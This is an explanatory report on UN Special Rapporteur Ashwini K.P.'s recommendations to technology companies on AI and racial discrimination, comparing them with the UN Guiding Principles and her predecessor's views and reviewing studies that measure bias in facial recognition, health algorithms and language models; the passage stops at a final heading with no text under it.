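# Ashwini K.P.'s recommendations to technology companies on AI and racial equality

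## Who made the recommendations, and the standard they rest on

Ashwini K.P. is an Indian political scientist who has served since 1 November 2022 as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance. In June 2024 she published a report on artificial intelligence (AI) and racial discrimination for the UN Human Rights Council, the body of 47 governments that appointed her. The report ends with recommendations to governments, to UN bodies and to companies that build or use AI. Her recommendations to companies are based largely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 text on how businesses should avoid harming people's rights.

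Before her appointment she taught political science and campaigned for the rights of Dalits, the people the Hindu caste order places lowest. When she was appointed, The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that she was the first Asian and the first Indian in the post. In her first report to the Council, she made the link between digital technology and racism a priority of her term (summarised in Nampijja, 2023, *The 53rd Session of the Human Rights Council*). She was still in office in October 2026, when she criticised Canada's treatment of foreign students (Hindustan Times, 2026, *UN Special Rapporteur on racism accuses Canada of scapegoating foreign students*).

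A Special Rapporteur can investigate, publish and make recommendations, but cannot force anyone to act on them. According to *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures* (2025), a handbook by the Geneva human rights organisation ISHR, rapporteurs are unpaid and are not UN staff, to underline their independence. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that one person may serve for at most six years, so Ashwini K.P. could serve until the end of October 2028.

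Most of her tools are for dealing with governments. She sends them letters about alleged violations, visits countries, and reports to the Council and the UN General Assembly. According to Nampijja's summary, she and her predecessors had visited 44 countries and sent about 500 such letters by 2023. The Universal Rights Group's *A Rough Guide to the Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council* explains that an expert must ask to visit a country and can go only if its government issues an invitation. She cannot fine a company or order it to hand over its data. When she presented her first report in 2023, several delegates asked how she planned to work with the technology industry.

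### How she made the 2024 report

Ashwini K.P. began with a public call for submissions, which closed on 31 March 2024. According to Media Rights Agenda's *OHCHR Calls for Inputs on the Relationship Between AI and Racial Discrimination*, she asked for examples of AI affecting racial equality, information on national laws, and accounts of what makes private companies respect human rights when they develop and use AI. Her report is dated 3 June 2024.

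In *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, Ashwini K.P. (2024) thanks law clinics at Harvard and Stanford for research support. Otherwise she relied on the submissions and on published academic studies, journalism and work by advocacy groups. She did not run experiments or audit any products. The submissions she cites came from governments, civil society groups, a national human rights commission and a group of experts in Brazil, but none came from a technology company.

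Her evidence is therefore only as good as the sources she cites, which vary in quality. Some are peer-reviewed studies with a clear method, but others are weaker. She reports that the Delhi Police's facial recognition system was accurate in only 2 per cent of cases, citing an Amnesty International campaign page. She also cites a 2019 finding that 90 per cent of people arrested in Brazilian cities through facial recognition were of African descent. Readers cannot work out an error rate from that figure, and to work out a disparity they would need to know who the police in those cities arrest by other means. She offers her examples as illustrations, and they are enough to establish that the problem exists, but not how common it is or which remedies work.

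Her examples come mainly from three domains. In policing and criminal justice, she covers facial recognition, gunshot detectors, software that predicts crime or reoffending, and autonomous weapons. In health care, she covers risk scores, disease detection and medical devices. Her examples from education include the algorithm that British authorities used to standardise school-leaving grades in 2020, after examinations were cancelled because of the pandemic. It lowered the scores of 40 per cent of students, many of them at schools in poorer areas, and the government then reversed it. For border control, social media and welfare systems, she refers readers to other UN reports. She gives hiring and lending no section of their own, though one of her clearest examples is about lending.

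### Four causes of discrimination

Ashwini K.P. argues that technology is not neutral, and she wants governments to consider AI in terms of systemic racism. She defines systemic racism as the laws, policies, practices and attitudes that together produce racial discrimination, whether or not anyone intends it. Four causes recur across the areas she examines.

The first is the data a system learns from. Some groups may be missing from it. A review of 21 public collections of skin images, with over 100,000 pictures, found a significant shortage of darker skin, and researchers have suggested that this is why cancer-detection systems perform worse on darker skin. Even plentiful data may record past discrimination. If police have long patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than others, their records will show more crime there, software trained on those records will send more officers there, and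 those officers will record more offences.

A system's design can discriminate even when its data represent everyone fairly. Someone has to choose what the system should predict and what to measure in its place. Her example is a lender that uses credit scores as a proxy for the risk of default. Credit scores correlate with race, often because of earlier exclusion, so using them may put borrowers of some races at a disadvantage even though race is not a criterion. More data of the same kind would not help, because the problem is the choice of measure.

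Some discrimination is deliberate. Ashwini K.P. cites reports of police forces aiming AI surveillance at particular communities, and of political actors using generated text and images to manipulate opinion along racial lines. A company will not detect this misuse by testing its product's accuracy, since greater accuracy may make the misuse more effective.

Her last cause is a lack of accountability. If a system's reasoning is opaque, or contract and intellectual property law keep outsiders from examining it, a person it has treated unfairly may find no evidence to bring to court. When a human official decides, a court can ask for reasons and look at documents. Ashwini K.P. describes algorithms as constantly updating themselves, but many systems in use do not change between releases. Her argument still holds, because a system can stay the same and still be too complex for anyone to trace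 a decision through it. Opacity differs from her other causes in that it makes biased decisions harder to find and correct, rather than making decisions biased.

### Why intent does not matter

She takes her definition of racial discrimination from the United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*, a 1965 treaty. Under Article 1(1), treating people differently, for example by excluding or favouring some of them, is racial discrimination if it meets two conditions. It must be "based on" their race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, and its "purpose or effect" must be to deny or weaken their equal enjoyment of human rights in any field of public life.

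Because the definition says purpose "or" effect, either is enough, and a complainant who can show the effect need not also prove that anyone intended it. This suits AI particularly well, because three of the four causes above can operate without anyone being hostile, and software has no motives for a court to examine. Ashwini K.P. concludes that governments have a duty to act on discrimination by AI whether or not it is intentional.

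The definition still leaves some room for dispute. The lender in her example could reply that a credit score is not "based on" race. She answers, in effect, that systemic racism includes indirect discrimination, and that the link between score and race often results from past exclusion. The Convention also doesn't specify how large a gap between groups must be before it impairs anyone's rights. Because the Convention's duties fall on states, she needed another standard for companies.

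### The Guiding Principles

Ashwini K.P.'s recommendations rest on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011. The document has 31 principles with commentary, divided into three parts. The principles apply to every business, whatever its size, sector or country.

States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuses by others, including companies. A state is not automatically responsible for a private company's abuses, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress them. The duty continues when a government contracts out a public service, which matters for AI because governments often hire companies to run AI systems for them.

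Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm they are involved in. This responsibility applies whatever the local government does, and it goes beyond complying with local law. A company cannot fulfil it by doing good elsewhere, so a donation to a coding school does not offset a discriminatory product.

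Under the remaining part, states must take appropriate steps to ensure that victims of abuses by companies can obtain a remedy, through courts or otherwise. A remedy may be an apology, compensation, a fine or an order to stop. Companies should also set up or join complaint procedures that affected people can use without going to court first.

How much a company should do depends on how it is involved in a harm. Suppose a developer trains a tool on old hiring decisions to rank job applicants by their CVs, then sells it to an employer, the deployer. The tool has learned to mark down applicants from colleges where most students are Black, and the employer follows the ranking and turns those applicants away.

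On a natural reading, the employer causes the harm because it makes the decision, so it should stop doing so and provide or cooperate in a remedy. The developer contributes to the harm, so it should end its contribution, help remedy the harm, and use its leverage (its ability to change the employer's conduct) to reduce any harm that remains.

The case is different if the developer sells a general program for sorting documents and the employer uses it to rank applicants although the licence forbids this. The developer may then be directly linked to the harm, through its product and its business relationship, without having contributed to it. It should still use what leverage it has, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but it need not provide a remedy itself. A developer therefore has an interest in describing itself as only linked to a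 harm when it has contributed. The drafters wrote for business in general and did not say how to tell contribution from direct linkage when software learns from data.

### Human rights due diligence, step by step

Companies should find and address such harms through human rights due diligence, a continuing process that Principles 17 to 21 set out in four steps. It resembles ordinary corporate risk management, except that the company must consider risks to other people as well as to itself. A hiring tool that is profitable, popular and legally safe might still fail because it harms applicants.

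The developer of the hiring tool would begin by assessing the tool's actual and potential effects. It should do this before the launch and again at intervals, since the tool, the employers and the labour market all change. It should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people the tool may affect, in this case job applicants from ethnic minorities, allowing for language barriers. If it cannot reach them, it can consult independent experts or civil society groups instead. It should also run a statistical test, although the drafters did not prescribe one. Such a test might show that the tool recommends 30 of every 100 white applicants for interview, but 18 of every 100 Black applicants with comparable qualifications.

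The developer then has to act on the finding. Someone at the right level of the company needs responsibility for the problem, a budget, and the authority to delay a release. The developer might stop the tool from using the name of the college, retrain it on better examples, or withdraw it. It can also use the contract to require, for example, that the employer have a person review rejections and report results back. According to the commentary, due diligence should start as early as possible because a company can already raise or lower human rights risks when it structures its agreements.

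The developer should next track whether its response worked, using both numbers and the experience of those affected, including complaints. This is harder for race because the developer needs disaggregated data, meaning results broken down by ethnic group, but the employer deals with the applicants and may never have asked them about ethnicity. The Guiding Principles' commentary on tracking mentions data broken down by gender but not by race. Ashwini K.P. complains of persistent gaps in racial and ethnic data. Without such data, a developer could formally complete this step and learn nothing about racial bias.

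Finally, the developer should communicate what it has done in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate. A company whose operations carry a risk of severe harm should report formally. Companies may withhold information where commercial confidentiality legitimately requires it. This exception is generally reasonable, but it may worsen her fourth cause of discrimination, because commercial secrecy helps stop outsiders from examining algorithms. A developer could publish the 30 and the 18 without revealing how its tool works, but the principles leave it considerable discretion over whether to do so.

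If people have already missed out on interviews because of the tool, fixing the next version won't help them. In addition to these steps, the developer and the employer should help remedy the harm, perhaps by reconsidering the applications.

Neither the recommendations nor the Guiding Principles legally bind companies. The Guiding Principles state that they create no new obligations under international law, and that the responsibility to respect human rights is distinct from legal liability, which national law largely defines. A developer that skips due diligence does not break the law by ignoring the Guiding Principles, though it may break a national law against employment discrimination. Careful due diligence does not automatically protect a developer from a lawsuit either. Only governments can make due diligence a legal duty, and Ashwini K.P. asks them to do so for all AI.

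## What the reports ask of companies

Ashwini K.P. ends her 2024 report with fifteen recommendations to governments and six to "business entities". The six take up about half a page. She addresses developers and deployers together, so each company has to work out which part of a recommendation applies to it.

### The six requests

Ashwini K.P. first asks companies to carry out human rights due diligence at every stage of design, development and deployment, so a developer would start before there is a product to test. One of her medical examples is an American calculator that estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean. Its designers included two correction factors for race, which lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women and may have discouraged clinicians from offering them a vaginal birth. Anyone who reviewed the formula before release could have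 seen the factors and asked what justified them.

An organization that deploys a tool needs to do its own assessment, because a tool that works for one population may fail with another. Ashwini K.P. reports that a growing number of Brazilian schools use facial recognition to take attendance and improve security. The municipalities and states behind these projects reportedly did not assess the risk of discrimination beforehand.

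Ashwini K.P. does not specify what an assessment must contain, who should carry it out or whether the company must publish it. She also refers to due diligence "assessments", which a company could read as requiring it only to assess. Under the Guiding Principles, a company must also act on what it finds, track the results and report them.

She also asks companies for "meaningful and effective" consultation with members of marginalised racial and ethnic groups, professionals in the field concerned, and experts on systemic racism. Each group is likely to notice different mistakes. Some health care algorithms, for example, use patients' past costs to decide who qualifies for extra care. A nurse could tell the developer that cost is a poor measure of need, and patients who had struggled to get treatment could explain why their own costs were low.

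Deployers would also benefit from consultation. In a case reported in the Netherlands, students of African descent had to shine lights on their faces before the software controlling access to an examination recognised them. An institution that had tried the software with some of its Black students would probably have found the problem earlier. But the company chooses whom to consult, when, and whether to follow their advice.

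Ashwini K.P. also recommends that companies develop protocols for "full transparency" about algorithmic decisions, at least for products with human rights implications. For example, the developer of a hiring tool could document what the tool predicts, what data it was trained on, and how its errors differ between groups. An employer using the tool could tell applicants that software ranked them.

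Ashwini K.P. does not say who should receive the information, though this affects what a company should provide. A rejected applicant wants the reasons for one decision, a regulator wants test results, and an employer needs to know the system's limits, such as groups nobody has tested it on. Her wording at most implies that the developer should disclose those limits. The company also judges for itself whether a product has human rights implications. She does not explain how "full" transparency fits with the commercial confidentiality that the Guiding Principles allow.

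Continuous monitoring is the only one of Ashwini K.P.'s six requests that explicitly involves looking for racial bias in companies' products. For this too, developers depend on deployers for results broken down by race or ethnicity, which are sometimes legally difficult to collect. Her predecessor as Special Rapporteur, E. Tendayi Achiume, noted in *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (2020) that some European Union countries prohibit collecting such data. Some countries record national origin instead, but Ashwini K.P. warned in 2025 that such substitutes make the data less effective and help to hide marginalised groups.

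The company must also decide what counts as bias. A tool that predicts whether people will reoffend can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them very differently. Suppose it is right about 65 of 100 Black defendants and 65 of 100 white defendants, but 25 of its 35 mistakes about Black defendants are wrong predictions that they will reoffend, compared with 10 of its 35 mistakes about white defendants. Ashwini K.P. cites an American study in which risk scores wrongly labelled Black people as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people. She does not tell companies which measure to use, how large a gap is acceptable or what to do when they find one.

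Ashwini K.P. wants everyone involved in designing, developing or deploying AI to receive training on racial discrimination, including implicit bias and systemic racism. This would include the managers at a developer who decide what a system should predict and the people at a deployer who act on its output. A study commissioned by the British government found that labelling an area a crime "hotspot" could prime police officers to expect more crime there, and make them more likely to stop or arrest people because of bias. Better software alone would not solve that problem. She lets companies decide how long the training should be, and does not ask them to check whether it changes anyone's decisions.

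The last and loosest request is that companies "contribute to efforts" to develop public education about AI that is centred on human rights. She reasons that people who understand AI and know their rights can help hold its users to account. A developer might pay for a course, and an employer might explain to applicants how its ranking works and how to challenge it. A very small donation would arguably meet this request. She asks governments for public education that covers AI's racially discriminatory effects, but she leaves this out of her request to companies.

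### When testing is useful

Ashwini K.P. argues for monitoring partly on the grounds that algorithms constantly update themselves, and so may come to rely on factors that nobody programmed them to use. Systems do find their own patterns during training, but many then stay the same until the next release.

Whether a model changes after launch affects when a company should test it. If a hiring tool rewrote itself every day, a test before launch would soon be out of date, and monitoring would be the main safeguard. If the model is fixed, a test before launch is much more useful, because its results should hold for that version as long as the applicants and the employer's use of the tool stay similar. An auditor can also submit the same CV under different names and repeat the test on the same model a month later. The obvious times to test are before each release and before a deployer puts the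 system to a new use.

Monitoring would still be necessary because the employer may start recruiting in another city, or its staff may begin to overrule the tool for some applicants but not others. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer might replace the model without telling the employer. Some systems also learn from the results of their own decisions, as when police retrain crime-prediction software on the arrests it led them to make. Her request is therefore still justified despite the objection, but companies should put more weight on testing before launch than her account of the technology suggests.

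### What the company list leaves out

Ashwini K.P. does not ask companies for several measures that follow from her own analysis, though she asks governments for most of them.

| Measure | Asked of companies | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | At every stage, with no criteria | Make it a legal duty, with criteria on racial bias and thresholds for testing data |
| Checks after launch | Continuous monitoring | Oversight, including regular audits |
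| Data | No request | Invest in data broken down by race and ethnicity |
| Diverse teams | No request | No request |
| Appeals | No request | Accessible processes with human review |
| Remedy | No request | Mechanisms that provide compensation and other redress |
| Bans or withdrawal | No request | Consider banning systems with unacceptable risks |

Her recommendations to companies leave out data, which is surprising because it is the first cause of discrimination she discusses. She notes, for example, that only a handful of the world's roughly 6,000 languages have good enough data for training AI models. A company that wants to sell a language model to schools could pay for better data in the languages their students speak, but she does not ask companies to do this.

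A request for representative data would need careful wording. Developers often train facial recognition models on too few pictures of people with dark skin, which makes the models worse at telling those people apart. Yet Black Americans are overrepresented in the police photograph databases that such models search, which also makes false matches more likely. Adding pictures of Black people to the training data would therefore help, but adding them to the police databases would do harm. Collecting more data can also threaten privacy. Ashwini K.P. describes cases in which health data reached law enforcement without the patients' consent. These difficulties might explain why she left the subject out, but she gives no reason.

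She also argues that the technology sector lacks diversity and that designers' backgrounds may lead them to build unconscious biases into their systems. None of her recommendations covers hiring or promotion. Consultation and training may partly make up for this, but they leave the same people in charge of the product.

The most serious gap in Ashwini K.P.'s list is remedy. Earlier in the report, she says that companies are responsible for remedying harm they cause or contribute to, but she leaves this out of her six requests. Suppose monitoring shows that a hiring tool still recommends 30 of every 100 white applicants and only 18 of every 100 Black applicants, even after the developer has retrained it. In the six requests, she does not ask the developer to withdraw the tool or the employer to reconsider the people it rejected. A manager who worked only from her list could therefore complete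 every item without helping any of the rejected applicants. The Guiding Principles do cover remedy, however, so a company cannot fairly claim that she has excused it from providing one.

### Her other requests to companies

Ashwini K.P. had already made six requests to technology companies in October 2023, in a report to the General Assembly on racist hate speech online. She asked the companies behind digital platforms to build human rights into product design and to review their products' effects periodically. She also asked them to bring their hate speech policies into line with international standards, explain those policies clearly, and consider ways for racial and ethnic groups to help shape them. Finally, she asked them to invest in knowledge of more languages and cultures, and to consider supporting digital literacy and efforts to counter hate speech.

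The request for investment is more concrete than anything in the 2024 list. Outsiders can compare the number of moderators with the number of users, but it is much harder to judge whether a consultation was "meaningful". Given the companies' power and profits, she considered their spending on the problem inadequate, especially in the global South. Amnesty International told her that during the 2017 conflict in Myanmar, Facebook had only five Burmese-speaking moderators for the region. In 2018 the company's chief executive testified that its AI systems had been unable to detect hate speech there.

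She also warned the platforms about the risks of a race-neutral approach and told them to take "specifically targeted steps" towards equality. The 2024 list is stronger on participation because she tells companies to ensure consultation, whereas in 2023 she asked platforms only to "consider" measures. That year she also asked governments, not the platforms, to improve access to remedies, so that gap in the 2024 list was not new.

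At a conference in Doha in May 2025, Ashwini said that developers should make sure AI decisions are explainable, according to Gulf Times' *Develop AI regulatory frameworks to ensure rights, inclusion of marginalised, says expert* (2025). This goes further than sharing information, because a company could publish a great deal about its hiring tool and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant the reason.

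Ashwini also discussed remedies in the speech, including appeals and human oversight. She called for AI systems to use encryption, collect no more data than they need and use it only for its stated purpose. She said systems with unacceptable risks "must be banned", whereas in 2024 she had asked governments only to consider bans. In the newspaper's account, explainability is the only one of these demands that she explicitly addressed to developers. Her call to collect less data could conflict with her request for monitoring, unless companies treat detecting bias as a good enough reason to record ethnicity.

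In a report dated two days after the speech, Ashwini K.P. discusses intersectionality, the way forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism combine. She makes recommendations to governments and UN bodies, but none to companies. Her argument still affects how a company should test for bias. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply for a job, and a tool recommends 30 per cent of each of the first three groups but only 18 per cent of the Black women. A test by race would show that the tool recommends 24 per cent of Black applicants and 30 per cent of white applicants. A test by sex would show the same six-point gap between women and men. Neither test would show that Black women are twelve points behind every other group.

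By July 2026, she had turned to racism in sport, the subject of a report she presented to the Human Rights Council that month (UN News, 2026). Her 2024 requests to companies that build or use AI are the fullest of those described here.

### How her predecessor differed

Achiume had addressed many of the same issues four years earlier, and was harsher about companies. She wrote that relying on them to regulate themselves is "a mistake, and an abdication of State responsibility". She argued that protecting marginalised groups can conflict with making a profit, and that when the stakes are high, companies will tend to put their duties to shareholders first. In her view, ethical commitments have little measurable effect on how companies develop software unless someone holds the companies to account. She warned that even a well-meaning company may treat racism as a purely technical fault, and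 that some would talk about human rights mainly for the good publicity.

Achiume described a "diversity crisis" in the technology sector, especially at the highest levels of decision-making. She wanted governments to work with companies, if necessary through binding rules, to ensure that racial and ethnic minorities are represented in all decisions about the design and use of technology. She thought this required a real shift in power, with decision-making roles for affected communities. Ashwini K.P.'s request for consultation is weaker, because a company can consult people and then ignore them.

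Achiume was also more direct about remedy. She named Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba, and said they had an important role in providing five kinds of redress to victims of racial discrimination linked to their products. Restitution restores people to their original position, which for a rejected applicant might mean a new interview. Compensation would cover lost earnings, and rehabilitation includes medical, psychological and legal help. Satisfaction can include disclosing the truth and accepting responsibility. Guarantees of non-repetition are reforms to prevent the harm from recurring. Ashwini K.P. uses the same five categories, but asks governments to provide the mechanisms.

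Achiume addressed most of her recommendations to governments and did not give companies a list of tasks. Ashwini K.P.'s list is milder, but it covers more of what a company should do during ordinary product development.

Both reports reject a "colour-blind" approach, which treats everyone the same and ignores how a technology affects particular racial groups. A colour-blind developer might delete race from its data and never compare results between groups, and would then be unable to monitor for racial bias. One sentence in Ashwini K.P.'s conclusions refers to earlier calls "for" a colour-blind approach, but this is evidently a slip for "against". Three sentences earlier, she says Achiume called on governments and companies to reject the approach, and Achiume's own report confirms this.

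### Voluntary and vague

Companies are free to ignore Ashwini K.P.'s requests, but she also says governments should make due diligence a legal duty for the development and deployment of all AI. In her view, the law should include explicit criteria for racial and ethnic bias, along with protocols and thresholds for testing data, and companies should complete due diligence before they deploy a system. She accepts that voluntary standards can help companies put legal rules into practice, but says regulation should not rely on them alone.

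Achiume insisted on mandatory assessments before public authorities adopt a system. Ashwini K.P. goes further and would extend the duty to private uses. Governments show some sign of moving in this direction. According to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights observed in June 2025 that states were increasingly replacing voluntary guidelines with binding legislation.

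Her answer is good, but it depends on governments passing due diligence laws and does not cover everything on her list. For example, she does not ask governments to make companies train their staff. In a country without a due diligence law, companies would have only the voluntary version, which has no thresholds and does not mention remedy.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Some flexibility is sensible, because a hospital's risk score and a police facial recognition system need different tests. But when she asks governments to set thresholds, she does not propose one or explain how to choose it. A law could follow her recommendation and still set a limit so loose that the hiring tool with rates of 30 and 18 per cent would pass.

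Others have since tried to give more practical detail. In a 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the same Working Group explained how the Guiding Principles apply to governments and companies that buy or use AI without developing it, and how people harmed by AI can obtain a remedy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published due diligence guidance in 2026 for companies that develop or use AI. A company that wants to carry out Ashwini K.P.'s requests would benefit from reading them alongside such guidance and from deciding what test result would stop a product's launch before it begins testing.

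## Experiments and measurements of whether the measures reduce bias

Researchers have tested several of the measures Ashwini K.P. recommends, and some she leaves out. The evidence is strongest for facial recognition, because an outsider can run a company's software on photographs of volunteers and count the mistakes.

### Testing facial recognition

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold for labelling faces as male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. The programs mislabelled 6 to 12 per cent of all faces, but 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of women with darker skin and at most 0.8 per cent of men with lighter skin. The pattern persisted among the South African portraits alone, so differences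 in picture quality between countries do not fully explain it.

In this study, Buolamwini and Gebru examined two public collections of photographs used to test such software, in which 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin. In one, only 4.4 per cent were women with darker skin, so a developer who relied on it could easily have missed the problem. Ashwini K.P. cites the study as showing that developers train the software on overwhelmingly white male faces, but the companies had not disclosed their training data. The study is therefore better evidence for testing each group separately than for any claim about training data.

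All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rate for women with darker skin had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft almost closed the gap between its best and worst groups, while IBM halved its gap. Amazon and Kairos were not in the first study. Amazon misclassified 31 per cent of women with darker skin, and Kairos misclassified 23 per cent.

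This suggests that companies respond when outsiders publish bad results that name them. It isn't proof, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they may have been improving too. Still, the three companies could have run the same test themselves before selling the software, and Ashwini K.P. asks companies only to monitor their own products.

Identifying the wrong person is usually more serious than guessing someone's sex wrongly. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns similar faces from police custody photographs. The police can set a threshold, the minimum similarity a face needs before the software returns it.

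The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. It balanced these photographs by sex and across white, Asian and Black people. In some searches the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, and in others it was not, so any match was false. The table shows the results at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
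|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was over a hundred times higher for Black volunteers than for white ones, although the white rate is based on very few errors. The rate for Black men was only 0.4 per cent, so results broken down by race alone would not have shown how concentrated the problem was among women. A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found only 87 per cent of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 98 per cent of the Asian ones.

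A higher threshold also gives the police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

A false match puts the lookalike in the database at risk, so it also matters whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match, at a threshold of 0.70, if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women make up 1 per cent of the arrests it used but would be 9 per cent of the false matches, while white men make up 69 per cent of the arrests and would be 29 per cent of the false matches. These estimates assume the laboratory's evenly balanced database, which the real one is unlikely to resemble. A company that tests only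 its algorithm will still miss part of the disparity, because some of it depends on how the deployer uses the product.

Better software can remove much of the trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs to test the algorithm chosen for a new Home Office service. Within a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and made no false matches in any group. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police had version 5.5 of the old software when the current version was 5.9, and the manufacturer said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

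Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes the Home Office's claim that its new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias". If the Home Office means the Idemia algorithm, the claim is true only at suitable settings. At a much stricter threshold, the algorithm found 97.4 per cent of Asian, 95.2 per cent of white and 92.5 per cent of Black volunteers, a difference the laboratory judged statistically significant. The test photographs were also mostly clear, whereas police pictures often are not.

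In November 2026 UK police inspectors reported that users of retrospective facial recognition had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. Those investigators needed training in the limits of facial recognition, which is more specific than the training on racism that Ashwini K.P. requests.

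The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50. At 55, it estimated one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers, none of them white, set off false alerts at that threshold. With so few errors, the test could hardly have detected a difference between groups, so it is better evidence that false alerts are rare than that they are equally likely across groups.

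### Data, engineers and training

In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a randomised experiment to study why one algorithm is fairer than another, which the tests above do not explain. About 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores. The researchers varied the engineers' training data, incentives and technical advice, and reminded some of them about bias. They then checked 8.2 million predictions against the real scores of about 20,000 people.

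Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. Given these results, Ashwini K.P.'s list of recommendations to companies has what looks like a serious omission, since it doesn't ask them to do anything about data.

The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on an implicit bias test wrote less biased programs. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. This is an argument for diverse teams, but a different one from Ashwini K.P.'s, which concerns designers' unconscious biases.

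The experiment is a limited guide to her proposals because its implicit bias test was about gender and careers, not race. The engineers also had no say in what to predict or whether to build the product, and a more diverse team might make the biggest difference in those decisions.

Evidence on implicit-bias training is discouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change people's scores on tests of implicit bias, but usually only slightly, and they generally produced trivial changes in behaviour. The changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. Most studies used a single short session, so longer programmes might work better.

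Ashwini K.P. also wants training to draw on research into how AI discriminates. The meta-analysis does not cover teaching engineers to recognise a bad proxy, which is quite different from trying to change their unconscious associations. A company that follows her recommendation would do well to spend most of the training time on such practical skills and check afterwards whether staff find more faults.

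### Choosing what to predict

Better data would not have fixed the health care algorithm that used past costs as a proxy for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an American hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for a programme of extra care.

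At that cut-off, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so low predicted costs often hid serious illness. A developer who tested only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have found little wrong.

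The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to combine predictions of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent.

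This supports Ashwini K.P.'s request for due diligence during design, provided that the due diligence includes checking whether the target is the right one. It also supports consulting people who know the field, although the study did not test whether a nurse or a patient would have spotted the error.

### Changing only a name or a dialect

Researchers can test whether a cue to race systematically changes a language model's answers by keeping everything else in the text the same. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models statements in African American English or in standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent of the others. Training with human feedback made the models more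 positive when they discussed Black people openly, but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested newer models on hiring, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the anti-discrimination instruction often failed and interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

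The researchers had more success when they altered the models themselves. They found patterns in the models' internal calculations that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised those patterns while the models ran. This typically brought the differences below 1 per cent, and always below 2.5 per cent, with little loss of performance. Only a company with access to a model's internal workings can do this, so an employer who rents a model over the internet has to rely on the developer.

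The exact figures may not apply to the more capable models that companies have released since. But the experiment shows why deployers should test a tool with their own job advertisements and instructions, and look for differences in both directions.

### Which measure of bias

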